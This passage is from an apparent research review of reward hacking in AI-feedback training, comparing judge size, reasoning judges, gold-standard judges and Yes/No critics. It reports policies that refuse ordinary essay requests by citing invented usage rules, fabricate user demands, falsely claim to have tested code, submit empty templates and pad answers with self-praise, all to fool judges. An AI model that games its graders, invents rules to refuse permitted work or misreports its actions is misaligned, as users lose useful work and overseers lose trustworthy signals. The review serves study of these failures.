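In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had already found fluent errors in a different setup. Zhou had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model grade its own GSM8K answers, then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%, which was low because Zhou had deliberately suppressed the model's reasoning. In a control that rewarded correct answers, acceptance did not inflate and accuracy rose by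 about 3 points.

Zhou also worked out how far acceptance can run ahead of accuracy:

acceptance − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × FPR − accuracy × FNR

FNR is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. If the judge accepts everything, the difference reaches its maximum, the share of wrong answers. At the starting accuracy of 21%, that limit is 79 points, and the difference reached 73.5 during training. When Zhou let the model reason before answering, its accuracy started at 84%, so the limit was 16 points, and the observed difference was 8.6. The risk is therefore greatest on hard problems, where the policy gives the judge more wrong answers to accept.

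### How much a larger judge helps

The clearest test of size in Wang's experiments comes from three Qwen2.5 judges paired with the smaller policy, which started at 33% accuracy.

| Judge's parameters | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Newly accepted share | Policy's accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% | 0.98 | 9% |
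| 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 0.82 | 25% |
| 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 0.37 | 33% |

The largest judge kept the policy from getting worse but did not improve it, and ended up accepting almost half of the policy's wrong answers. That judge was also about 15 times the size of the policy, and a developer training its largest model has no judge that much larger.

A larger judge isn't a dependable check after training either. Zhou gave the self-graded model's wrong answers to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge that was not used in training. It accepted 57% of the wrong answers from before training and 77% of those from after. Llama and Gemma judges also accepted more of the wrong answers from after training. Wang found weaker transfer to a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge. Answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen2.5 judge hardly fooled the Llama judge, while those that had fooled the two larger Qwen2.5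 judges partly fooled it.

The evidence for larger judges is more favorable in creative writing. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy against judges of five sizes and rated its stories with a separate 32-billion-parameter judge. Among judges that returned only a verdict, moving from 4 billion to 14 billion parameters raised the policy's rating from 1467 to 1630 Elo points. On the usual Elo scale, a gap of that size means winning about 72% of direct comparisons. Enlarging a judge can therefore help even when it is already as large as the policy.

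However, the 32-billion-parameter judge had also labelled the training data for the smaller judges, and all the judges came from the Qwen3 family. The policies may therefore have learned to match preferences that the judges share. With the 4-billion-parameter judge, 94% of the stories from the policy's best checkpoint began with the same line.

Larger judges can do worse even when they have a reference answer, as Zhao and colleagues found when they tested Qwen2.5 judges on empty answers. Zhou found that how a judge uses its ability can matter more than its size. The 4-billion-parameter judge could solve 93% of the problems, yet it accepted 72% of the trained policy's wrong answers even when the prompt told it to recompute the solution. When Zhou made it write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%. A judge that reaches its answer independently accepts a wrong one only if it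 makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate cannot exceed its own error rate, here about 7%. A more capable judge helps here because it makes fewer mistakes. In a similar test on programming problems, answering first made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge worse, since most of its own solutions were wrong. The method also needs answers that can be matched exactly, so it cannot be used for essays.

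### Judge skill and the capability gap

The results for the three Qwen judges have two possible explanations: hacking could depend on the judge's own skill at telling right answers from wrong ones, or on the gap between the judge's capability and the policy's. Replacing a small judge with a large one changes both, so the results don't show which explanation is right. If only the judge's skill matters, a judge that is good enough today will still be good enough for a stronger policy, but if the gap matters, developers will have to improve their judges as fast as their policies.

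Several researchers have favored explanations based on the gap in capability between judge and policy. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels (2025) models oversight as a game between two players of unequal strength, in which the chance of success depends on the capabilities of both. In the Google DeepMind paper *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) state that hacking worsens when the judge is weaker than the policy. Huang and colleagues also assumed a gap when they guessed that their policy was too weak to find their original judge's flaws.

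Wang looked for pairings in which the two explanations predict different results. He measured a judge's skill on answers from the untrained policy by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The gap was logit(AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)).

For the smaller policy with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the AUC was 0.844 and the gap was 1.69 + 0.71 = 2.40. For the larger policy with the 7-billion-parameter judge, the AUC was 0.873, but the gap was only 1.49 because the policy was also stronger. If a larger gap protects the judge, the first pairing should have taken at least as long as the second to reach a newly accepted share of 0.5. Instead, the first reached it at about step 26 and the second at about step 90. Two other pairings chosen in the same way also contradicted the gap explanation, reaching 0.5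 at about steps 19 and 37.

Across all 12 pairings, the level where the newly accepted share settled had a rank correlation of −0.69 with AUC (−0.94 to −0.14) and −0.30 with the gap (−0.80 to 0.34). The judge's skill, measured by AUC, seems to be the better predictor of that level, but the interval for the difference between the two correlations extends to zero. Neither AUC nor the gap was clearly correlated with the speed of hacking.

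More pairings of the same kind would help only a little. Wang's formula subtracts a fixed number for each policy, so ranking the seven pairings with the smaller policy by gap gives exactly the same order as ranking them by AUC. The same is true of the five with the larger policy. Only a comparison between policies can separate the two explanations, and there were only two policies. The AUC also depends on the policy as well as the judge. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge scored 0.844 on the smaller policy's answers and 0.808 on the larger one's.

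The experiment also barely tests the case that worries Kenton and colleagues. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that solved 58.5% of the held-out problems, while the policy solved 61%. It showed no sign of a gap effect, but its newly accepted share settled at 0.98, compared with 0.97 for Wang's comparison judge, so there was almost no room for a worse result.

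If the gap mattered, a larger policy should also hack the same judge sooner. With the 7-billion-parameter judge, the two policies reached a newly accepted share of 0.3 at about the same time, but the larger one reached 0.5 sooner. With the 3-billion-parameter judge, the larger policy reached 0.3 later. Gao and colleagues found no extra overoptimization in their larger policy, but noted that this contradicted some of their unpublished results. Raychev and colleagues saw an 8-billion-parameter policy peak at about step 130 and a 4-billion-parameter one at about step 320, but only with judges that write out their reasoning.

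Both explanations may be partly right. The exposure measure from Lyu and colleagues depends on both models, so a change in either can start an exploit. The measure would be hard to apply to fluent errors, because they don't share a pattern that a simple rule can count.

### Judges of equal size from different families

In each family Wang tested, the larger judge accepted fewer new wrong answers. Across families, size predicted acceptance poorly. With the smaller policy, the newly accepted share settled at 0.37 for the 7B Qwen judge, 0.67 for the 8B Llama judge and 0.85 for the 7B OLMo judge.

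One reason is that models of equal size differ in how well they grade mathematics. Before training, these three judges had AUCs of 0.885, 0.842 and 0.829, the same order as their resistance to hacking. But AUC doesn't fully explain that resistance, because the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had an AUC of 0.844, almost the same as the Llama judge's, and still ended up at 0.82.

Judges may also favor the style of their own model family. The policies had learned to mark their final answer with "####". In several runs against the smaller Llama judge, they switched to "The answer is", a phrase common in Llama's output. In one run, the judge accepted 95% of the wrong answers in the new format and 81% of those in the old one. In all eight runs against the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the policies kept the original format.

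Wang also looked for a better warning sign than AUC. He screened eight measures on the first eight pairings, chose the one that best tracked the outcomes, and committed to his predictions for three new judges before seeing their results. The chosen measure ordered two of the three pairs of judges correctly, while AUC ordered all three correctly. This is weak evidence for AUC, because a random ranking of three judges is correct one time in six.

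For off-the-shelf judges, AUC on the policy's own answers still looks like a better guide than parameter count. This may not hold for judges fine-tuned for grading, since the more accurate of Huang and colleagues' two judges was the one their policy hacked.

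## Judges that reason before scoring

Developers can also strengthen a judge by having it write out its reasoning before it gives a score. This kind of judge, called a reasoning judge, uses more computation on each verdict but doesn't need more parameters. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Yale, compared reasoning judges with judges that output a score immediately. It used a broad mix of everyday requests, many of which have no reference answer. In the first results, the reasoning judges seemed to have solved reward hacking, until the researchers read the policies' responses.

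### Training judges on a stronger model's scores

The gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and Liu and colleagues used about 164,000 of its scores to fine-tune Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges. They chose gpt-oss-120b partly because it shows its reasoning, which they could use as training data.

The non-reasoning judges learned to predict the score alone. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its score, a step known as distillation. GRPO then rewarded them for landing close to the gold score:

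reward = (81 − (judge's score − gold score)²) / 81

Here 81 is the largest possible squared error. If the gold score is 7 and the judge gives 5, its reward is 77/81, or about 0.95. This second stage mostly fixed formatting. After distillation alone, 5% to 10% of the judges' outputs were malformed, for example because they never stopped, and GRPO cut that to under 1%.

Liu and colleagues then used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B as policies. The runs lasted up to 1,200 steps, without a KL penalty, on prompts the judges had not seen in training. The gold judge scored the checkpoints on 1,000 held-out prompts. A full run took about 120 hours on 32 GPUs, plus another 32 GPUs to run a reasoning judge.

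The judge's prompt already included a defence, because policies in preliminary runs had written answers designed to manipulate the judge. The prompt marked where the answer began and ended, and included an instruction to treat any answer crafted to get a high score as very poor.

### Agreement before training, and scores during it

Before training any policy, the researchers measured each judge's agreement with the gold judge on 738 examples, using Krippendorff's alpha scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Fine-tuning raised agreement far more than reasoning did. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge scored 41.7 before fine-tuning and 87.8 after it. The fine-tuned reasoning judges scored 85.9 with 4 billion parameters, slightly below the fine-tuned non-reasoning judge, and 89.3 with 8 billion.

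In training, the large judge did much worse. Most policies trained against the non-reasoning judges reached the maximum reward of 9, but their gold scores peaked and then fell. By the end, every policy was severely hacking its judge. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, much as in Wang's experiments on school mathematics, but even the largest did not prevent it.

Policies trained against the reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters also reached rewards of almost 9, and this time their gold scores rose too, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Policies trained against the smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, still lost gold score late in training, though less than those trained against its non-reasoning counterpart.

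A developer who plotted reward against the gold standard would have concluded that the larger reasoning judges worked. The only odd feature was the sudden acceleration, which Liu and colleagues took as a sign that the policies had discovered an effective strategy.

### Refusals that cite invented rules

One test prompt was a request for at least 350 words on the habits a person should change to become successful. After 1,100 training steps against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the Llama policy refused. Its stated reason was that the platform's usage policy did not allow it to write any text. The output then announced the end of the response but continued with praise for the refusal and a list of the supposed rules, which banned 350-word texts, personal development plans and questions about habits. The rest repeated that the request broke the rules and that the refusal was correct.

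The gold judge treated the invented rules as real, concluded that refusing was therefore the right response, and gave it a score of 9. The judge's own prompt did not ban essays, and it instructed the judge to consider first whether the answer carried out the user's instruction.

The trick probably works because refusing is sometimes correct. To grade a refusal, a judge has to know whether the request was forbidden, and here the policy supplied the rule itself. This is prompt injection, text that a model mistakes for instructions or context from someone else. The gold judge still missed it, even though OpenAI had trained gpt-oss-120b with prompt injection in mind and Liu and colleagues had rewritten the judge's prompt several times, with rules aimed at this exact pattern.

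The Llama policy used the strategy consistently in the more than 100 outputs the researchers inspected. A user who asked it for an essay would have received nothing useful, so the late rise in its gold score did not reflect better answers. The inspection does not show whether the slow rise before step 700 reflected better answers.

### A high rank on a public benchmark

The refusals also fooled a judge that had no part in the training. Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. On its 250 creative-writing prompts, the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy scored 89.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, just above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and not far below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's 500 harder prompts, which include software and mathematics problems and for which answers are compared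 with those of a stronger baseline, o3-mini. The Qwen policies did worse on the benchmark, and Liu and colleagues attribute this to differences between the base models.

The researchers also tried judges that choose the better of two answers. An answer's reward was its win rate against the other seven answers in its group. Eight answers form 28 pairs, and training took about six times as long, so the researchers tested only the Llama policy with 8-billion-parameter judges. The reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge on 94.8% of pairs, and the non-reasoning judge agreed with it on 90.0%. Again, the policy hacked the non-reasoning judge, and its gold score rose when it was trained with the reasoning judge.

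The policy trained with the pairwise reasoning judge did even better on Arena-Hard. With the benchmark's style correction, it scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%. Without the correction, it scored 99.2% and 97.2%, ahead of every other model in the comparison.

When a prompt asked for a Python script that takes a screenshot of a video every 10 seconds, this policy wrote a script and claimed to have tested it on a Mac, although it could not run code. It then wrote a false version of the user's request that added demands, including two exact headings and the word "done" at the end. It wrote a second copy of the script that met those demands, then added dozens of lines announcing the end of the text. GPT-4.1 listed the extra demands as the user's own and marked down o3-mini's script for ignoring them.

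The benchmark has the judge write its own answer to these harder prompts before comparing the others. That step had nearly eliminated false positives in Zhou's mathematics tests, but it failed here because GPT-4.1's answer copied the policy's script and used the invented headings. Zhou's judge could also see the policy's answer, but a wrong number does not change the problem to be solved.

*Debate as Reward* (2026) describes another case in which a judge did the policy's work. The policy was supposed to propose research ideas, and the judge compared each proposal with the abstract of a real paper. The average reward stayed near zero for six epochs (passes through the training data), then rose sharply and settled near the maximum of 1 by the eleventh. The policy had learned to submit an unfilled template, with placeholder text in place of the idea. The judge filled in the missing idea from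 the abstract, found that it matched the abstract, and gave full reward.

### Which parts of the reasoning judge mattered

Liu and colleagues varied the judges to find out why the gold scores had risen. The table orders the judges by their agreement with the gold judge, measured before any policy training.

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' results under the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
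| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, distilled reasoning | 89.3 | Strong rise |
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning without distillation | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, distilled reasoning, medium length | 86.0 | Weaker than with full-length reasoning |
| 4B, distilled reasoning | 85.9 | Strong rise |
| 4B, reasoning without distillation | 85.1 | Reward hacking |
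| 8B, distilled reasoning, short | 79.9 | More severe hacking than with medium length |

The judges trained with GRPO alone, without distillation, also reasoned before scoring, but they never saw the gold judge's reasoning. Policies hacked them much as they hacked the non-reasoning judges, so reasoning before scoring was not enough to make the gold score rise.

Liu and colleagues conclude that supervising each step of a judge's reasoning can matter more than supervising its final score. A less encouraging possible explanation for the same result is that distillation taught the judges to make the gold judge's mistakes, so an answer that fooled one was likely to fool the other. Without distillation, a policy could find tricks that worked only on its own judge, and the gold score would fall. The refusals fit this explanation well, but it must be incomplete, because GPT-4.1 also accepted the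 refusals and no judge in the experiment had learned from GPT-4.1.

Training with an off-the-shelf 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge raised rewards rapidly but produced only limited gains under the gold-standard judge. This result fits both explanations, because the off-the-shelf judge had learned neither the gold-standard judge's skill nor its mistakes.

The length of the judges' reasoning also mattered. The researchers had the gold judge reason at lower effort and distilled the shorter traces into new judges. The judges' reasoning averaged 43 tokens at low effort, 200 at medium effort and 982 at high effort. Policies reached high rewards sooner against the low-effort judge than against the medium-effort one, and hacked it more severely. Since full-length reasoning also led to the refusals, a higher gold score here doesn't show that the answers were better.

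Rubrics did not substitute for reasoning. The gold judge wrote a list of criteria for each prompt, and the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge received the list both during its training and when grading the policies. Its agreement rose from 87.8 to 89.7, the highest in the table, but the policies still hacked it.

A KL penalty did not help either. Liu and colleagues tried four strengths, from 0.001 to 0.1, with the Llama policy and the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge, and saw similar hacking at every strength. The test did not include a reasoning judge, so it does not show whether a penalty would have kept a policy from discovering the refusals.

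### Why static scores mislead

The judge with the highest agreement in the table was hacked, while one of the two judges that led to a strong rise ranked sixth of eight in agreement. One reason for this mismatch is that the 738 test examples came from the same collection as the judges' training data, and a pool of ordinary language models had written the answers in that collection. The test therefore did not measure how a judge would treat a refusal backed by invented rules.

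A reward model's benchmark score can also be a poor predictor of how well the policy trained with it performs. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compares static benchmark scores with the results of PPO training. In one group of eight reward models, the benchmark scores ranged from 55.5 to 68.5, but the trained policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best policy.

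A static test may work better if it also checks the judge's stated reasons. *R-Align* (2026) found that a judge's accuracy on preference labels only weakly predicted how well policies trained with it performed. A score that also checked the judge's reasons correlated with policy performance at 0.947 on one dataset, HelpSteer3. Such a score could identify judges that reach the right verdict for a bad reason, but not necessarily a judge like gpt-oss-120b, whose reasons may be sound until it scores an answer written to mislead it.

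Raychev and colleagues ran the closest later test of reasoning judges and got almost the opposite result to Liu and colleagues' curves. They trained reasoning and non-reasoning judges for creative writing and had them choose between pairs of stories the policy had just written. The reasoning judges were more accurate on the static test at every size, but in seven of eight matched settings, the non-reasoning judge produced the policy with the higher peak rating from the gold judge. On average, the peak was 126 Elo points higher. Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 points compared with 60.

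The two studies may not conflict. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges with GRPO alone, and their gold judge returned only a verdict, so there was no reasoning to distil. Liu and colleagues' judges also failed under those conditions. Neither experiment isolates the effect of reasoning, because the non-reasoning judges were also trained differently, by ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

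Raychev and colleagues also found that further training can make a judge more accurate but less useful for training a policy. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge was 79.2% accurate after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the earlier version produced the better policy. In a separate comparison, a policy trained with a fully trained reasoning judge peaked at 803 Elo points, then fell to 501 by step 460. By then, a policy trained with the off-the-shelf version, which was only about 60% accurate, had reached 542.

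### A gold standard that is fooled too

Gao and colleagues had worried that a critic and a gold standard might share mistakes, and the refusals show how badly this can distort an experiment. The gold judge was about 30 times the size of the 4-billion-parameter judge and much more capable, but it was not independent, because it had supplied the smaller judge's training data, including the reasoning. Both judges also had the basic weakness of treating the policy's text as a source of facts about the task.

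Keeping the gold standard out of training would be safer but not foolproof, since GPT-4.1 wasn't used in training and still accepted the refusals. GPT-4.1 and the gold standard both come from OpenAI, so they may share weaknesses that other companies' models lack. Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 over Gemini 2.5, Arena-Hard's other standard judge, because GPT-4.1's results are easier to reproduce. They therefore don't show whether a judge from another company would also have accepted the refusals.

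A second judge can change the result even without an obvious trick. Raychev and colleagues had a different model, with 235 billion parameters, compare the best stories obtained with reasoning and non-reasoning judges in two settings. Under the original gold judge, the non-reasoning stories led by 135 and 269 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 69% and 82% of comparisons on the usual scale. Under the new judge, they won 17 of 40 and 25 of 40, or 52.5% overall (95% confidence interval 41.7% to 63.1%). The sample was small and the new judge used different criteria, but much of the original lead may reflect the gold judge's preferences.

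Several judges are harder to fool than one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* replaces the single gold judge with a panel of three frontier models from different families. This reduces the influence of any one model's quirks, but not of the mistakes the models share. In Zhou's experiment, a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges accepted an answer only if all three judges accepted it. The panel accepted 44% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards, even though the training reward came only from the policy's own verdicts. Zhou could measure this because the problems had known answers.

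Open-ended tasks have none, but simple statistics can help. Tracking the share of answers that are refusals would have exposed the first Llama policy immediately, but not the pairwise policy, which wrote a script before inventing the user's demands. Liu and colleagues found both tricks by reading the policies' outputs, and researchers found the exploit in *Debate as Reward* by reading answers that had received full reward.

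## Yes-No critics and contrasting questions

A developer can also ask one judge several questions about each answer, chosen so that a text written to satisfy one question does badly on another. Gallego (2023) proposed an early form of this defence in *ZYN*, which turns a question such as "Is this movie review positive?" into a reward without preference labels or a separately trained reward model.

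The critic in most of the experiments was Flan-T5-large, a model trained to follow instructions. Its prompt contains the policy's text, then the question, then the word "Response:". A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and tokens with higher logits are more likely to come next. ZYN uses only the logits of "Yes" and "No" for the first token after the prompt, so each grade takes one pass through the critic, which never writes out an answer.

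### Why rewarding "Yes" alone failed

The simplest reward is the logit of "Yes". Gallego tried this in preliminary experiments, and the policy collapsed early. Training had raised the logits of both "Yes" and closely related tokens, including "No", so the reward no longer reflected the critic's assessment of the text.

A token's probability depends on how its logit compares with all the others. Suppose the critic gives "Yes" 2.0 and "No" 0.5 for one review, and "Yes" 5.0 and "No" 6.0 for another. The critic favors "Yes" for the first review and "No" for the second, but a reward equal to the "Yes" logit is much higher for the second. A policy can then earn more reward by writing text that makes the critic more likely to reply with either "Yes" or "No", regardless of which it favors. This could plausibly explain the collapse, but Gallego gives no figures or sample texts from those runs.

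Using the probability of "Yes" among all tokens would only partly solve the problem. If "Yes" rises from 30% to 45% while "No" rises from 10% to 50%, the reward goes up even though "No" is now the more likely answer. *TOPReward* (2026) uses this kind of reward, the log probability of "True" when a model judges whether a robot has completed an instruction.

### Contrasting "Yes" with "No"

ZYN's remedy is to reward the probability of "Yes" when "Yes" and "No" are the only options:

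r = exp(v_Yes) / (exp(v_Yes) + exp(v_No))

Here v_Yes and v_No are the two logits. With logits of 2.0 and 0.5, the reward is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65), or about 0.82. Adding 3 to both logits leaves the reward at 0.82, because it depends only on their difference. The other review, with logits of 5.0 and 6.0, now gets 0.27. Lee and colleagues' reward model used the same formula to compare two answers, while here it compares two possible replies from the critic.

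Gallego also describes two variants and recommends choosing between them for each task. One is the log odds, log(r / (1 − r)), which equals v_Yes − v_No, or 1.5 in the example. The other shifts and scales the probability, giving 10 × (r − 0.5), or about 3.2, with the settings from the movie-review experiment.

These choices change how much the policy gains when the critic is more confident. If v_Yes exceeds v_No by 4 for one text and by 8 for another, the probabilities are 0.982 and 0.9997. The probability reward is almost the same for both texts, while the log-odds reward is twice as large for the second. Multiplying the probability by 10 also makes a KL penalty in PPO ten times weaker relative to the reward. It doesn't change the advantages in GRPO, which divides by the group's standard deviation.

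*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) compared several such rewards in a GRPO pilot, all derived from the same two-way judgment by a teacher model. Rewarding the logarithm of the probability raised accuracy on mathematics and programming problems by an average of 13.3 percentage points, compared with 9.0 for the plain probability and 7.3 for a yes-or-no verdict. The logarithm spreads out the low scores, so an answer at 0.10 gets a much higher reward than one at 0.01, which may help a policy that is still mostly failing. The pilot used only one random seed and about 300 test problems in each subject.

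Contrasting "Yes" with "No" doesn't correct a critic that is confidently wrong. Wang's judges, which graded answers to school mathematics problems, also based their reward on this contrast, but the policies still learned to get wrong answers accepted.

### A comparison outside reinforcement learning

The appendix to ZYN compares "Yes" alone with a contrastive reward, but in a search experiment that didn't update the generating model's weights. Gallego had XGen-7B, an instruction-tuned model, both write 500 movie reviews and act as the critic. The search sorted the reviews into cells by topic and sentiment and kept the best review in each cell. One version measured sentiment by the "Yes" logit for a single question, and the other by the average contrastive score for eight questions, such as whether the reviewer enjoyed the plot and whether they would recommend the movie.

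The single-question version filled 73 cells with an average quality score of 8.77, and the eight-question version filled 76 with an average of 10.13. The sample texts show the difference more clearly. In the cell for the most negative reviews of a movie's photography, the single-question version kept a reply asking for the name of a movie to review, while the eight-question version kept a harsh review of the camera work and lighting.

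A reply that contains no review provides little evidence for either "Yes" or "No". The "Yes" logit alone can therefore make the reply look extremely negative, while a contrastive score would probably put it nearer the middle. The experiment can't confirm this, because the two versions differed in the number of questions as well as in the use of "No".

### Adding a question about repetition

The contrast between "Yes" and "No" works within one question. ZYN's second kind of contrast sets one question against another, and combines the scores in a weighted average:

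r = w₁ · r₁ + w₂ · r₂ + … + w_K · r_K

Each rᵢ is the score for one question, and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Gallego argues that several questions are harder for a policy to exploit than the quirks of one.

For movie reviews, the first question was "Is this movie review positive?" and the second was "Is this text too repetitive?" The second question has its labels reversed, so the policy earns more when the critic favors "No". Both questions had a weight of one half. In an invented example, one review repeats the same praise in a loop and another praises a movie in varied sentences:

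| Review | Positive | Not too repetitive | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looping | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
| Varied | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The looping review would win by 0.07 on the first question alone, but it loses by a wide margin when both are used. The second question separates the two texts so strongly that a weight of only about 0.08 is enough to put the varied review ahead.

Adding more questions doesn't automatically provide this protection. The eight sentiment questions in the search experiment all favor praise of features such as the plot, actors or soundtrack. Using all eight could reduce the effect of one badly worded question, but a page of stock compliments might do well on every one. The repetition question helps because it penalizes a text for something that the sentiment question may reward. It still relies on the same critic, whereas an ensemble uses several separate reward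 models.

### Results on movie reviews

Gallego used PPO to train GPT-Neo, with 1.3 billion parameters, and a 137-million-parameter GPT-2 model already fine-tuned on movie reviews. The test prompts were the first two words of 64 real reviews. A separate sentiment classifier served as the gold standard.

The paper reports the critic's positivity score and the average for both questions, but not the repetition score. Since the two questions had equal weights, the "not too repetitive" column below is calculated as twice the average minus the positivity score. Rounding could put each value off by about 0.015.

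| Policy | Critic: positive | Critic: average of both questions | Critic: not too repetitive (arithmetic) | Classifier: positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| GPT-2 after training | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| GPT-Neo before training | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| GPT-Neo after training | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.99 |

The classifier's scores indicate that the reviews became more positive, but it might also give a high score to "wonderful" repeated 50 times. The evidence on repetition is much weaker. For GPT-2, the implied score rose from about 0.55 to 0.67, which accounts for only about a fifth of the rise in the average. After training, the critic still put about a third of its probability on the text being too repetitive. This score also comes from the same critic that supplied the training reward, so it could have risen because the policy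 had found text that the critic misjudged as less repetitive.

The main paper and its appendices include no sentiment run without the repetition question and no measure of repetition separate from the reward. Gallego proposed the defence and used it in a successful run, but did not isolate its effect.

The paper's other training runs each used a single question and contrasted "Yes" with "No". In one set, the policy learned to write prompts for image generators, and Gallego states that the results avoided repetition. However, one printed sample describes a "tall tall tower", and another lists "Butterfly, Butterfly". Training may not have caused these repeats, since a sample from the untrained model uses "looming" four times in one description. None of the samples shows complete collapse, so contrasting "Yes" with "No" may have been enough for those tasks. But these few samples come from other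 tasks, so they can't show whether the sentiment policies needed the second question.

### Later tests of added questions

Developers have since added similar questions to longer lists of criteria written for each prompt. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) added the same requirement to every list after policies began writing overviews of an answer instead of the answer.

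*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a Meta study on following complicated instructions, provides the closest test of removing such questions. The policy, Llama 4 Maverick, had started adding claims that its response met every requirement. The researchers added two questions to the criteria for every prompt: whether the response was free of oddities such as long self-evaluations, and whether it was complete, without breaking off in the last sentence.

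When trained without the two questions, the policy again tended to write self-evaluations or very long responses. One prompt asked for up to five number jokes for a kindergarten class. The policy trained with the questions wrote five jokes and stopped. The policy trained without them followed each joke with a note on how it met the requirements, announced revisions, and then repeated the whole set over and over until the text broke off.

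This is better evidence than ZYN provides, because a degenerate output returns when He and colleagues remove the added questions. But they don't report how often such outputs appeared with and without the questions, or how removing the questions changed the benchmark scores.

The added questions may also need a capable judge. He et al. fine-tuned their judge on human verdicts, which raised its agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728 on the F1 score, where 1 is perfect. A policy trained against the judge without this fine-tuning was asked for a party invitation with five exclamation points, and it rewrote the invitation repeatedly while counting them. If that run included the two added questions, as the standard method does, they did not prevent this repetition.

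A stronger test would vary one added question and measure the outcome independently. For repetition, a program can count how often sequences of words recur. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) reports that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had a repetition score of 11.51 before training and 13.58 after training with an ordinary reward from a list of criteria. The score was 7.52 after training with the paper's own method, which compares answers in pairs and changes the order of training. The experiment did not test a repetition question, but the same count would show whether one works. A developer could also check beforehand whether the critic recognizes repetition. *RLBFF* (2025), which trains a critic to answer "Yes" or "No" on one principle at a time, includes avoiding repetition among the principles in its benchmark.

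### When a high score offsets a low one

An average can still favor a repetitive text if the text does well enough on the other question. Suppose a glowing but repetitive review scores 0.99 for positivity and 0.45 for not being repetitive, while a milder, more varied review scores 0.70 on both. The repetitive review gets the higher average, 0.72 to 0.70. If the reward were the lower of the two scores, the varied review would win by 0.70 to 0.45.

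He et al. avoided this problem by giving a reward only when the response met every criterion, so a policy that failed either added question received no reward. On their benchmark, this policy met every criterion 58.1% of the time, compared with 53.6% for a policy rewarded for the share of criteria it met. The benchmark favors the stricter reward because it also counts only responses that meet every criterion. The policy with the more lenient reward still did better on instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation, by 64.4% to 56.4%.

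*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested more directly the effect of adding up scores, using medical advice from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy. Training on a weighted sum of criteria raised the policy's score on similar criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The policy could miss the most important decision, such as telling the user to seek emergency care, and make up the points with easy additions like a reminder to drink water.

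The researchers then sorted the criteria into groups without changing their wording, and gave credit for a group only if the answer met all of its criteria. The score on the physicians' criteria was 34.9, which recovers about a third of the loss. Their full method, which scored 36.8, also gives each group a failure clause that cancels the group's credit if the answer does something like delay urgent care. The clause resembles ZYN's repetition question, except that meeting the group's criteria can't make up for triggering it.

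Removing the failure clauses lowered the score from 36.8 to 34.5, a difference within the variation between runs. The clauses had a clearer effect on the reward itself. When the researchers added a needless high-risk medical test to existing answers, the weighted sum rose by 0.3 points, while the reward with failure clauses fell by 5.8. Strict pass-or-fail scoring may not be essential, since a version with partial credit for each group scored 36.3. All these versions scored well below the untrained model, partly because the groups' scores are still added together and the policy can raise its reward by writing more.

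If none of the questions covers a quality, no way of combining the scores will protect it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, judges rated a trained policy's answers on a scale from 1 to 7 without seeing the criteria. The answers gained 1.07 points in completeness but lost 2.91 in conciseness and 0.85 in factual correctness.

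## Constitutional AI: many principles and softened labels

A developer can also spread many questions over the training data by asking one question about each pair of answers. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes the first large use of RLAIF, in which researchers at Anthropic did this. A short list of written principles, the constitution, replaced human labels for harmful replies. The work also provides an early example of reward hacking, because with too much training the policy scolded users or comforted them in stock phrases.

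### Choosing between two replies under a principle

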